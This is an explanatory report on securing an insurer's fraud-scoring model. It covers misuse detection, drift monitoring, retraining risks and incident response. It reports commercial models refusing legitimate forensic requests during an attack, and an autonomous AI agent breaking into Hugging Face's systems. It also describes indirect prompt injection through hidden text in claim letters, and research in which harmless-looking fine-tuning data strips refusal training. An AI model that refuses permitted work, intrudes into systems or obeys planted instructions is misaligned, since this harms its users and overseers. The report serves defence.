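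These are not typical detection times. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, undetected misuse can't appear in the report, and the report gives the dates of both the first request and the ban for only a few cases. OpenAI's reports have a similar gap. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators matched text from two groups of ChatGPT accounts to posts on the social network X, but the company doesn't disclose what first drew its attention or how long the accounts had been active.

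Users often supply the best evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which one worker asked ChatGPT for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". The workers also had the model write daily reports on how much money to take from each victim. Those reports suggested income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not check this independently, and scammers may exaggerate to their managers.

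A provider also learns little from a refusal about what the user does next. In the same report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

### Stolen keys

Criminals now steal access to language models to use or resell it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for the stolen credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges in some cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies on several continents.

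Theft of computing power tends to show up in the bill. The insurer could set an alarm at ten times a partner's normal traffic, or 500 queries a day for the average partner (an illustrative figure). But a fraudster who needs just 50 scores would only double that partner's traffic for one day, and many honest partners have days that busy.

The network address is a better sign for a business customer. A partner's claims software probably connects from a few fixed addresses, so the insurer can reject the partner's key from any other address. A thief would then have to work from inside the partner's network. Short-lived keys also help. If the key that criminals used for three weeks had expired after seven days, they would have lost access within a week unless they could also steal its replacement.

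Many key thefts begin with carelessness. Anthropic reports that customers most commonly expose keys by accident, in public code, phone apps, websites and software packages. The insurer can search public code for its own keys, which is easier if they all start with the same distinctive letters. It should also tell partners whom to call if they lose a key. The thief's activity appears under the partner's name, so staff who see strange requests should consider theft before accusing the partner of misuse.

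### A fraudster who edits the claim

The third case is the hardest to detect with content checks, because a false claim may contain nothing forbidden. The input validation that RAND recommends catches contradictions but misses consistent lies, so the insurer has to rely mainly on regular audits of how partners use the interface.

The insurer can group requests that share a policy, a vehicle and an accident date, then see what changed between versions. Honest partners also resubmit claims to correct a date or add an invoice, but a fraudster looks for a low score and files the version that received it.

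The insurer could therefore count how often the filed version of a claim has the lowest score. If the changes had nothing to do with the score, this would happen one time in five for claims with five versions. In an illustrative set of 20 such claims, the insurer would expect four, and ten or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Honest corrections may also lower scores, because errors can look suspicious, so the insurer should compare each partner with similar firms instead of relying on the one-in-five figure.

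The test needs a record of which claim the partner eventually filed. It also fails if a fraudster tries out versions of the claim on a stolen copy of the model, because then only the outcome of the claim can show that the score was wrong.

### How drift can hide an attack

Owners of scoring models usually also watch the overall distribution of scores. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each score band with the share in an earlier period. For each band, the owner calculates:

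(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the index is the sum over all bands. Both factors have the same sign, so every change adds to the total and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. An empty band makes the formula unusable, so analysts usually merge it with its neighbour.

Suppose the insurer's scores moved like this (illustration):

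| Risk band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 76% | 0.06 × ln(0.76 / 0.70) = 0.0049 |
| Medium | 20% | 19% | −0.01 × ln(0.19 / 0.20) = 0.0005 |
| High | 10% | 5% | −0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.10) = 0.0347 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.040 |

Many analysts treat an index below 0.1 as stable, so a total of 0.04 would raise no alarm. Yet the high-risk share has halved, and with 3 million claims a month, 150,000 fewer would go to the top of the investigators' list each month. The index would not reach 0.1 until the high-risk share fell to about 2.8%, assuming all the missing high-risk claims moved to the low band.

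Staff also can't tell an attack from a natural change by the index alone. A hailstorm that brought in 3 million extra honest claims, none of them high-risk, could produce the same shares as an attack. Counting the high-risk claims would help, because there would still be 300,000 after the storm but only 150,000 if fraudsters had learned to lower their scores. If both happened in the same month, staff might attribute the whole change in the index to the storm.

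A small attack barely changes the index for all claims. If one garage's customers moved 200 false claims a month from the high band to the low one, the index would be about 0.00000005. The insurer should therefore calculate the index separately for each partner and, where there are enough claims, for each garage and type of damage.

Separate calculations also allow a stricter alarm. For a partner with 1,500 claims a month, random variation alone would push the index above 0.01 about once every 1,000 to 2,000 months. Across 2,000 partners, that means one or two chance alarms a month. The shift in the table would almost certainly set off an alarm for any partner where it occurred. Seasonal changes and new business would cause more alarms, so staff would still have to check what had changed.

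The comparison period also matters. If the insurer compared each month only with the one before, the high-risk share could fall by a tenth every month and halve in seven months while the monthly index stayed at only about 0.001. Also comparing each month with a fixed reference period makes this slow decline visible.

None of these measures shows whether the scores are right. To check them, the insurer could investigate 300 randomly chosen low-risk claims a month. If 1% of low-risk claims are normally false, investigators would expect to find three. An alarm set at eight false claims would go off by chance in about one month in 84. If the true rate rose to 3%, the alarm would catch it in the first month about two times in three. However, an investigation can take months, and the insurer may already have paid the claims by then.

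### Keeping logs without creating a new target

All these reviews need records, which contain people's names and details of their accidents and sometimes injuries. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, preventing fraud and securing a network can be legitimate reasons to process personal data. But an organisation should collect only what it needs for a stated purpose and keep it no longer than necessary. Health data have stricter conditions. The insurer therefore can't keep every claim forever in case it proves useful, or quietly reuse its security logs to set prices.

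Some customers ask for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to want this. However, the platform that served life scientists used such a service to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude that way after the first bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires some retention. The case for retention is weaker for a fraud-scoring model, which can do much less damage.

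Stored content can also reach outsiders. When Chinese developers passed their own users' conversations to Claude, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. A year of the insurer's full logs would hold 36 million claims with their scores (illustration). A thief would get the customers' details and far more material for copying the model than any single partner could collect.

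The insurer can reduce both risks in several ways:

- It can replace names and policy numbers with codes calculated using a secret key. The same policy always gets the same code, so fifty versions of a claim still match. The key matters because, without one, a thief could calculate the code for every possible policy number and look up the answers. The coded logs remain personal data as long as the insurer can reverse the process.
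- It can keep different records for different periods, such as full claims for 90 days, coded records for a year and only totals after that. A thief would then find about 9 million full claims instead of 36 million. A 30-day limit would cut this to 3 million, but the start of a month-long campaign would already be disappearing when staff noticed it.
- It can run the checks while the request is in memory and store the full content only if a check flags it. This suits a partner that insists on minimal retention. The price is that staff can't go back and search old requests for a pattern they have only just learned to recognise.
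- It can store logs in a separate account where the model's administrators can add records but not change or delete them, and require two people to approve any search of full claims.

The separate account protects the logs against tampering as well as theft. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want owners to protect the integrity and availability of logs as well as their confidentiality, because an intruder who can edit the logs can remove the evidence of the intrusion. The insurer should also record every search of the logs, because an employee who looks up a neighbour's claim there is also misusing the system.

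## When does a change call for a new risk assessment?

Monitoring shows whether a system behaves as its owner expects, but those expectations come from a threat assessment that may be months old. A change to the system or its surroundings can make part of that assessment wrong, though most changes don't. A workable rule is to reassess when a change could alter a decision in the threat register, such as a rating, the choice of a control or someone's acceptance of a remaining risk.

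### Where the triggers come from

| What changes | Examples for the insurer (illustration) | Who hears of it first |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Retraining, a new data source, scores that come with reasons, permission to write to the payment system | Engineers |
| Its use | A health insurer becomes a partner; partners start paying low-scoring claims automatically | Sales staff |
| The threat | A published attack on the hosting company's processors; a tool that makes copying cheaper | Nobody, unless it is someone's job to look |
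| The rules | A new legal deadline, or a standard that partners ask about | Lawyers |

Changes in how a system is used are easy to miss because the code stays the same. For example, if partners stop reading low-scoring claims before paying them, a fraudster who gets a low score no longer has to fool a person as well. The impact of evasion then rises, even though the insurer has changed nothing.

A cheaper attack can also change a decision by itself. The insurer's control against copying breaks even when the yearly chance of copying is 7.5%, so a new attack tool that raised the estimated chance from 5% to 10% would make the control worth buying.

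ETSI's European standard is strictest about changes to the system. It requires owners to address the security risks of every new or updated setting, and to assess the risk of any permission the AI system receives on another system. They must also repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The standard recommends regular reviews of the threat model but does not require them.

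### Reviews by calendar and by trigger

A yearly review is easy to plan and remember, but it can leave changes unreviewed for months. If the insurer makes six significant changes a year at random times and reviews its register every January, each change waits an average of six months for review. On average, about three changes are therefore live without a review.

A trigger-based review would catch those changes promptly if someone recognises them. It misses slow growth because no single step looks important. If the insurer gained 1% more partners each month, it would have 13% more after one year and 82% more after five. Staff may also learn to describe changes in ways that avoid a review.

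The two methods work best together. A trigger starts a short review of the affected lines, and once a year the team redraws the whole system from scratch. The insurer should measure growth from the last full assessment, not from the previous month, for the same reason that it compares drift with a fixed reference period.

### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Retraining calls for a new risk assessment even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo some of that. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful test requests that received a clearly harmful answer rose from about 6% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16% for a small Llama 2 model.

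The choice of training examples can affect a model's safety, even when the examples look harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or in their effect on training. After training on 100 of these, a Llama 2 model went along with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a person checking the data would have had no reason to remove.

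*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights. This would explain why further training can overwrite it without much visible change elsewhere.

The model's activations may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing reliably. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a linear probe can still detect harmfulness, which is encouraging for owners who use one, as Anthropic does. They would still have to test the probe on every new version, because retraining changes the activations it reads.

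More training doesn't necessarily repair the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that a damaged model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, and scored 95 for misalignment. After additional training on harmless data, it gave a judgmental and stereotyped description and scored 55. This is one example, not an average, but it supports ETSI's advice that operators should be able to restore a known good state, because going back to the old weights is more dependable than training the model further.

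### What retraining can lose or let in

These results don't apply directly to the insurer's fraud model, which doesn't refuse requests, but a scoring model can lose other protections. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), Angioni and colleagues found that some attacks that had failed against an image classifier succeeded after an update, even when the update made the model more robust overall.

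Poisoning through data from daily use has also happened in practice. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in March 2016. After users fed it offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, later described at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers had reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Google noticed those attempts. An insurer that lets partners report which claims were honest is open to the same kind of manipulation.

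Checking training examples one at a time may not reveal an attack. *Safety Offset Learning* describes attacks that encode harmful requests and answers so that each example looks harmless. Another attack uses only harmless requests, with answers that first refuse and then comply, which teaches the model to continue after a refusal. According to ETSI's standard, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The standard therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, so that they can later check whether a reported attack affects them.

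### Security regression tests

A security regression test checks whether an update has broken protections that used to work. The owner keeps a record of every attack that has ever succeeded, along with others from red-team exercises and public catalogues, and tries them all on the old and new versions before release.

The total can hide a loss. Suppose the insurer tests both versions on 500 manipulated claims (illustration):

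| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught it | 430 | 20 |
| Old version missed it | 25 | 25 |

The new version catches 455 claims, up from 450, but fraudsters can now use 20 tricks that used to fail. A report that gave only the totals would not show this. If those 20 all involve one type of damage, they could be worth far more to a fraud ring than the 25 newly caught claims are to the insurer. Someone should examine the 20 before the update goes live.

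A small test can detect a large loss of safety. If a fine-tuned language model gave harmful answers to 16% of dangerous requests, as the small Llama 2 model did, a test with 30 such requests would have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. At a rate of 1%, the insurer would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance.

A language model's answers also vary, so one attempt per attack isn't enough. An attack that works 5% of the time will usually fail when a tester tries it once, but 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of revealing it.

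The tests cover only attacks that someone has thought of. A model with a backdoor passes them unless the test set happens to contain the trigger. The set also becomes less useful if engineers train on it, because the model may learn to resist only those attacks. The insurer should keep part of the set away from the training team and have people invent new attacks after each major change.

### The insurer starts reading letters

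Suppose the insurer fine-tunes an open language model on old letters from claimants and adds it to the system to read new ones. The model extracts facts for the fraud model and writes a summary for the claims handler. The system previously received only structured details from partners with valid keys, but now it also receives free text from anyone who files a claim.

The main new danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. A claimant could add a line to the letter in white type, instructing the model to record that receipts are attached. The model receives its own instructions and the letter as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish them. Checking the partner's key and network address doesn't prevent this attack, because an honest partner forwards the letter.

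The original register had six lines, and four of them need new controls:

| Line in the register | What changes | Control that no longer suffices | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters probe for claims that pass | Any claimant can try, without a stolen key | Alerts on near-identical claims, because one hidden instruction can appear in unrelated claims | A search for invisible text and repeated phrases across letters |
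| Someone corrupts the retraining data | Claimants' own words may enter the training data | Checks on new labels, because the label can be right while the text is hostile | No letters in training until the claim is closed; a record of each letter's source |
| An outsider learns about a person's claim | The model may repeat details of injuries from old letters, so the impact rises from medium to high | Less detailed scores, which do nothing about text | Removal of names and health details before training |
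| A tampered library or model file runs hostile code | The insurer now depends on another outside model and its software | The list of components approved before the change | Scans of the new files, and fresh evaluations of the downloaded model, which ETSI requires |

The other two lines change less. Partners who receive the summaries could train a copy on them, and an attacker could steal a second weights file, although much of that file's value comes from an open model that anyone can download.

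The register also needs a new line for hidden instructions that alter the facts or the summary. A filter will catch some of them, but attackers can keep trying. If each letter had a 2% chance of working, a ring that sent 50 would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

A better control is to limit what a hidden instruction in a letter can do. The insurer could let facts from letters raise a fraud score but never lower it. A hidden instruction could still keep evidence from the fraud model, but the claim would score no lower than it did before the insurer read letters. However, an honest claimant couldn't use a letter to explain something suspicious, so a person would have to consider that explanation.

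This rule doesn't protect the handler, who may trust a false summary. The insurer should show the original letter beside the summary and test whether handlers notice planted errors. If owners rely on human oversight as a control, ETSI requires them to verify the technical measures that support it.

The insurer should also give the language model no tools. A model that can only fill in fixed fields and write a summary can't send a customer's file to a stranger. Letting it email garages for missing invoices later would call for another assessment. The standard also requires the developer to manage the extra risk from abilities the insurer doesn't need, such as reading images when the model is used only for text.

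Fine-tuning on old letters might weaken the model's resistance to hidden instructions, just as fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. This is an inference, because the studies measured responses to harmful requests, not hidden instructions. The insurer can check by planting the same instructions in 200 test letters and running the letters through the model before and after fine-tuning.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

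The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification under the AI Act as a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a provider has to treat a system as new and have it assessed again after certain changes, which may include a new operating system or software architecture. A system that keeps learning after launch doesn't need a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. A provider therefore has good reason to include retraining and foreseeable security updates in the first assessment.

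Providers of high-risk systems must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life to check that it still complies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, makes the monitoring plan part of the technical documentation and postpones the main high-risk rules from their original start in August 2026:

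| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and voluntary template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, including older ones |

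Older systems outside the public sector stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Whether a system counts as older depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market. This gives owners a reason not to redesign an exempt system to make it safer, because doing so may bring it under the full rules. Neither the amended article nor the recital that explains it makes an exception for security.

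Guidance on which changes count as substantial modifications is still incomplete. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this, but *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft guidance of May covered only which systems are high-risk. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

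The insurer's model is probably not high-risk if it only detects fraud in car claims. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance, and it covers credit scoring with an exception for fraud detection. If a partner used the scores to price health cover or to decide whom to hire, that use could make the system high-risk. The partner could then take on the provider's legal duties, and the insurer would generally have to help by providing documents, information about known failure modes and technical access. A new use proposed in a sales enquiry can therefore have larger legal consequences than a new model.

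### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers agree some changes before they make them. A predetermined change control plan is optional and covers changes that would otherwise need a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes its contents:

1. A description of each planned change, specific enough for the manufacturer to test.
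2. A protocol for data, retraining, evaluation and release, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as the system's sensitivity and specificity (how well it recognises diseased and healthy tissue) stay above a set level. A version that processes images 20% faster and passes the tests can go to hospitals without another application. A version for a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application because the plan doesn't cover it. A planned change that fails its tests also falls outside the plan and will usually need a new application.

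Advance approval probably encourages security updates that the manufacturer can foresee. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, expect a plan approved in advance to bring model updates to market faster, and advise manufacturers to link planned updates to their cybersecurity and monitoring procedures. This is a legal opinion, not a measurement of how quickly manufacturers fixed problems.

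For many ordinary patches, a plan makes no difference. Under the FDA's general guidance on software changes, a patch that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device normally needs no new application. But if an unexpected attack forces the manufacturer to retrain the model in a way the plan doesn't cover, the manufacturer may need a new application. Adding a plan to a device already on sale may also require one. Advance approval of a plan neither causes nor removes the delay from these applications.

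The insurer could write a similar plan for its monthly retraining without asking any regulator (illustration). The plan might allow only closed claims as new data and require staff to examine every attack that the old version caught and the new one misses, and to keep the previous weights ready. An update that met these conditions could go live without a meeting, and any other change would trigger a review. The plan could also let the head of security release an urgent fix first and complete the assessment within a week, so that a known vulnerability doesn't remain until the next committee meeting.

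## What should happen after an alarm?

If the insurer's engineers react to an alarm by restarting a suspicious server, they erase its memory, which may hold the only proof of an attack. Incident responders therefore confirm the incident first, then preserve evidence, contain the damage, remove the cause, restore the service, notify those affected and learn from what happened. These steps overlap, and some legal notification periods begin on the first day.

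### Confirming the incident and preserving evidence

Alarms involving a model are harder to confirm because the model's behaviour may not repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden instruction in a letter fools the insurer's language model 5% of the time. Engineers who try 20 times to reproduce the failure then have a 36% chance of never seeing it. A fraud score should repeat, but only if engineers still have the same model version and inputs, including any claimant history that the insurer added from its own files that day. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, therefore recommends keeping the raw outputs along with the prompts and settings behind them in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

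The number of suspicious events is also a poor measure of the damage. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into production systems at Hugging Face. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions, but Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. The agent made every destructive call to the cloud service in a test mode that only simulates the result.

According to its technical report, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed these actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Important evidence may therefore lie outside the owner's systems, so the owner should quickly ask hosting companies and other providers to keep their records.

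CoSAI wants responders to make forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before they contain the attack. Copying the insurer's 200-megabyte model takes seconds, but copying a one-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second, and the intruder might still be active during that time. The owner of a large model might do better to disconnect the server from the network, leave it running, and then copy both the files and the memory. A copy of the files alone would not show the kind of tampering in graphics memory that Stojaczyk and Tinoco demonstrated.

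Hugging Face analysed the attacker's log with language models, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't tell whether an investigator or an attacker was submitting the attack commands. The team switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one. CoSAI adds that attackers can target AI analysis tools too, so investigators should consider running these tools in isolation.

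### Containing, repairing and restoring

The insurer can often contain the damage without switching the model off. As an illustration, if it stopped paying low-scoring claims automatically, fraudsters would lose most of their gain while honest partners would still get their scores. It could also return to an older version of the model or send doubtful claims to investigators.

Someone needs the authority to choose the response. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out and lawyers advise. The commander or a deputy has to be reachable at all hours. The Hugging Face intruder spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

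Removing the cause is familiar work when the cause is faulty code or a stolen password. Hugging Face closed two flaws that had let a malicious dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. One of the credentials had been shared and carried full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Poisoned data are harder to remove because deleting the records leaves their effect in the weights. The owner has to find every model version trained on those records, and then retrain. Finding those versions requires a record of the user data used in each training run, which CoSAI considers essential.

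Investigators may not know which version was the last clean one. Suppose the insurer has kept 24 monthly versions, and investigators know one type of false claim that the current version passes. They can test a claim of that type on version 12, then on version 6 or 18 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Five tests are enough to find where the fault first appeared, provided every later version also has it. If it first appeared in version 17, the insurer can run version 16 while it retrains on data without the suspect records. Version 16 is eight months behind, so it will miss newer kinds of fraud.

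If the investigators don't know what the poisoned model gets wrong, they can't test for it. The insurer would then have to go back to a version from before the attacker could have reached the data. Whichever version it chooses should pass the security regression tests before going live.

The insurer must also revisit decisions it made with the poisoned model. Eight months of claims come to 24 million. If a clean model moved 0.1% of them into a higher risk band for innocent reasons, investigators would have 24,000 claims to read, so they should begin with those that share a garage or repairer with the known false claims.

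CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks of the end of an incident to find weaknesses in the system rather than assign blame. The insurer should add what it learns to its threat register and its set of test claims.

### Four kinds of incident

For the insurer, the response might differ like this (illustration):

| Incident | First move | Evidence to keep | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected copier | Return coarser scores, cap the partner's queries and ask for an explanation | All queries from the account and any linked accounts | Test the partner's own model if the contract allows it; end access if the evidence holds |
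| Stolen weights file | Close the thief's route and replace every credential the thief could have seen | Access logs, server memory, the hidden mark in each copy | Call the police and lawyers; watch for claims that someone has tested offline; bring the next version forward |
| Poisoned model | Stop automatic payments and return to an older version | The suspect weights, the training data and the record of who supplied them | Retrain, then recheck past decisions |
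| Misused account | Suspend the key and phone the partner | Requests, network addresses and times | Give an honest partner a new key; look for the same signs in other accounts |

Once a model has been copied, its owner can't recall the copy. The insurer can cut off access for someone copying its model, but that person keeps the answers already collected. A court can order a thief to delete a stolen file, though it can't confirm that no other copy exists. Trade-secret law may help more with a stolen file than copyright does with copied scores, but the owner generally has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the file secret. Records of who could open the file can serve as evidence of those steps.

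The insurer can still make the stolen copy less useful by giving the live model information that the thief doesn't have, such as each garage's history in the insurer's private files. The copy would then be a worse guide to the live model. Retraining on the same data would achieve little against a fraudster, because inputs that fool one model often fool a similar one.

### Block at once or keep watching?

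Blocking a suspect reveals that they have been detected. NSA, CISA and FBI report that when a provider blocks one route, the companies they accuse of copying automatically switch to another. These companies also check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. Watching for longer before blocking may reveal linked accounts. Blocking a single account would have done little against the campaign that OpenAI found in July, which involved thousands of users.

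Waiting does far more harm in some cases than in others. As an illustration, a partner who has been copying for 90 days at the average rate already has 4,500 answers, and another week adds 350, or 8%. Stolen access to a large language model is much more urgent. Greig reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access.

A simple rule is to block when

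p × W > (1 − p) × B

where p is the chance that the suspicion is right, W is what each further day of misuse would cost, and B is what each day of a mistaken block would cost. Suppose a blocked partner had to check its 50 daily claims by hand at $20 each, so that B is $1,000. After a first alarm that is right only 8.7% of the time, as in the earlier example, W would have to exceed about $10,500 a day to justify a block. If further evidence raised p to 50%, $1,000 would be enough.

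The rule leaves out some of the harm to a wrongly blocked customer. Claimants may wait longer for their money, and the partner may switch to another provider. The block can also come when the customer urgently needs the service, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused their requests during an attack.

While the insurer investigates a suspected copier, it could replace scores with broad bands instead of fully blocking access, and promise a decision within two working days. It should immediately suspend a key that looks stolen, since it can give the real partner a new one the same day.

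### The Fireworks breaches, seen by a customer

An owner that rents its servers may first hear of an attack from the hosting company. The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI can be followed almost day by day, because one customer, the software company Notion, published its own timeline. The dates below come from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), from Greig and from Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026):

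| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone has misused its internal credentials |
| 23 October | An outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a security incident |
| 24 October | An intruder uses that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and runs a program there |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders accessed a small set of data; Notion finds only synthetic test data in it |
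| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns Notion that the intruders may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms the final dataset, which includes transcripts of customers' AI chats |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers; Fireworks updates its public notice |

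Notion was right to disconnect before it had all the facts, although it lost a product feature and its supply of open models as a result. Deleting the data was riskier, because two days later Notion had to use a dataset supplied by Fireworks to work out which customers were affected. An owner in this position should take its own copy of the data and logs before deleting anything from a compromised host.

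Fireworks reported overly optimistic early findings twice, first in its public notice of 9 October and then in its first message to Notion, which concerned only test data. A first notice should therefore state what investigators have not yet checked.

Notion heard nothing until nine days after the second intrusion, and its affected customers waited another week. The attack on Cursor, which started with a key stolen from Fireworks, happened in the meantime. The insurer's contract with a host should therefore require the host to warn it within a day of any suspected intrusion, so that the insurer can replace its keys.

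The data may matter more to outsiders than the models do. Uber has told drivers that thieves took their licences from a vendor, which TechCrunch identifies as Fireworks. Bot Mutiny counts about 7,870 people in notices from three US states, but Uber has not given a total.

### What guidance for AI incidents adds

NIST published the third revision of SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, in April 2025. CoSAI explains that the revision replaced a fixed sequence of phases with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The guide is a good basis for handling a stolen key or file, which takes much the same work as any other intrusion, but the owner of a poisoned model still has to work out what "recover" means.

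CoSAI fills part of that gap with advice on rollback, retraining and copies of weights. However, none of the six ready-made procedures in its sample library deals with a stolen weights file or someone copying the model, and the one for poisoned training data ends after a scan and a human review. The insurer would have to write the missing procedures and steps itself.

The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published in January 2025, describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with the US government and one another. It includes checklists of what to send. The playbook is useful for the notification step but won't help an engineer choose a clean version.

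Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, also extends existing incident response, with particular attention to malfunctions. NIST hasn't settled how much new guidance AI needs. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, put the question to a NIST workshop in May and proposed separate work on attacks against AI and on harm from its misuse or malfunction. Someone who copies a model could fall under either, because their examples place model theft in the first group and distillation to make an uncensored model in the second.

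### Who has to be told?

Several EU laws set deadlines, and one incident can trigger more than one of them:

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers a report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A data breach likely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the regulator; without undue delay to people at high risk |
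| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident in their computer systems | 4 hours after rating it as major, and within 24 hours of discovery |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and devices for the EU market | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident that affects the product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
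| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as grave harm to health or property | Generally 15 days |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a final report is due 14 days after a fix for an exploited flaw becomes available, or one month after the fuller notice of a severe incident. The reporting rules also cover products already on the market. A standalone scoring service is probably outside the Act. If the insurer sold claims software to its partners, and that software couldn't work without the scores, the Act would probably cover both the software and the scoring service.

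An EU insurer's tightest deadline would therefore usually come from DORA. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that DORA and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential sectors, can already apply to incidents that involve AI. The AI Act's duty will probably have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply, from December 2027. Article 73 will then also restrict investigations that alter the system before the provider has informed the authorities. According to Standard Intelligence, an unofficial compliance guide, this means the provider must secure the evidence before any rollback.

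A partner with a valid key could copy the model without exposing personal data, interrupting the service or exploiting a flaw, so the copying might trigger none of these duties. The insurer could then decide whom to tell. American law adds more deadlines, because all 50 states have their own rules on notifying people of data breaches.

### Sharing signs of an attack

Another insurer can act on a network address, a stolen-key pattern or the wording of a hidden instruction without knowing whose claims it came from. CoSAI recommends removing personal data before sharing these details and using STIX 2.1, a standard format that security software can read. It also concedes that open sharing remains difficult, partly because companies find it easier to withhold information than to anonymise it.

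The insurer should share technical signs of an attack, such as network addresses, early but take longer to name a suspect. A false alarm about an address does other firms little harm, but an accusation of copying could ruin an honest partner. Attackers also change addresses, so much of the list might already be useless if the insurer waited for its final report.

### Retiring a model safely

Deleting a model from the registry leaves copies in backups, on rented servers and in old test systems, so the secure deletion that ETSI's standard requires starts with finding them all. Cryptographic erasure helps with copies that nobody remembers. The owner destroys the encryption key, which makes every copy that depends on it unreadable, but unencrypted copies, such as a file on a laptop, can still be read.

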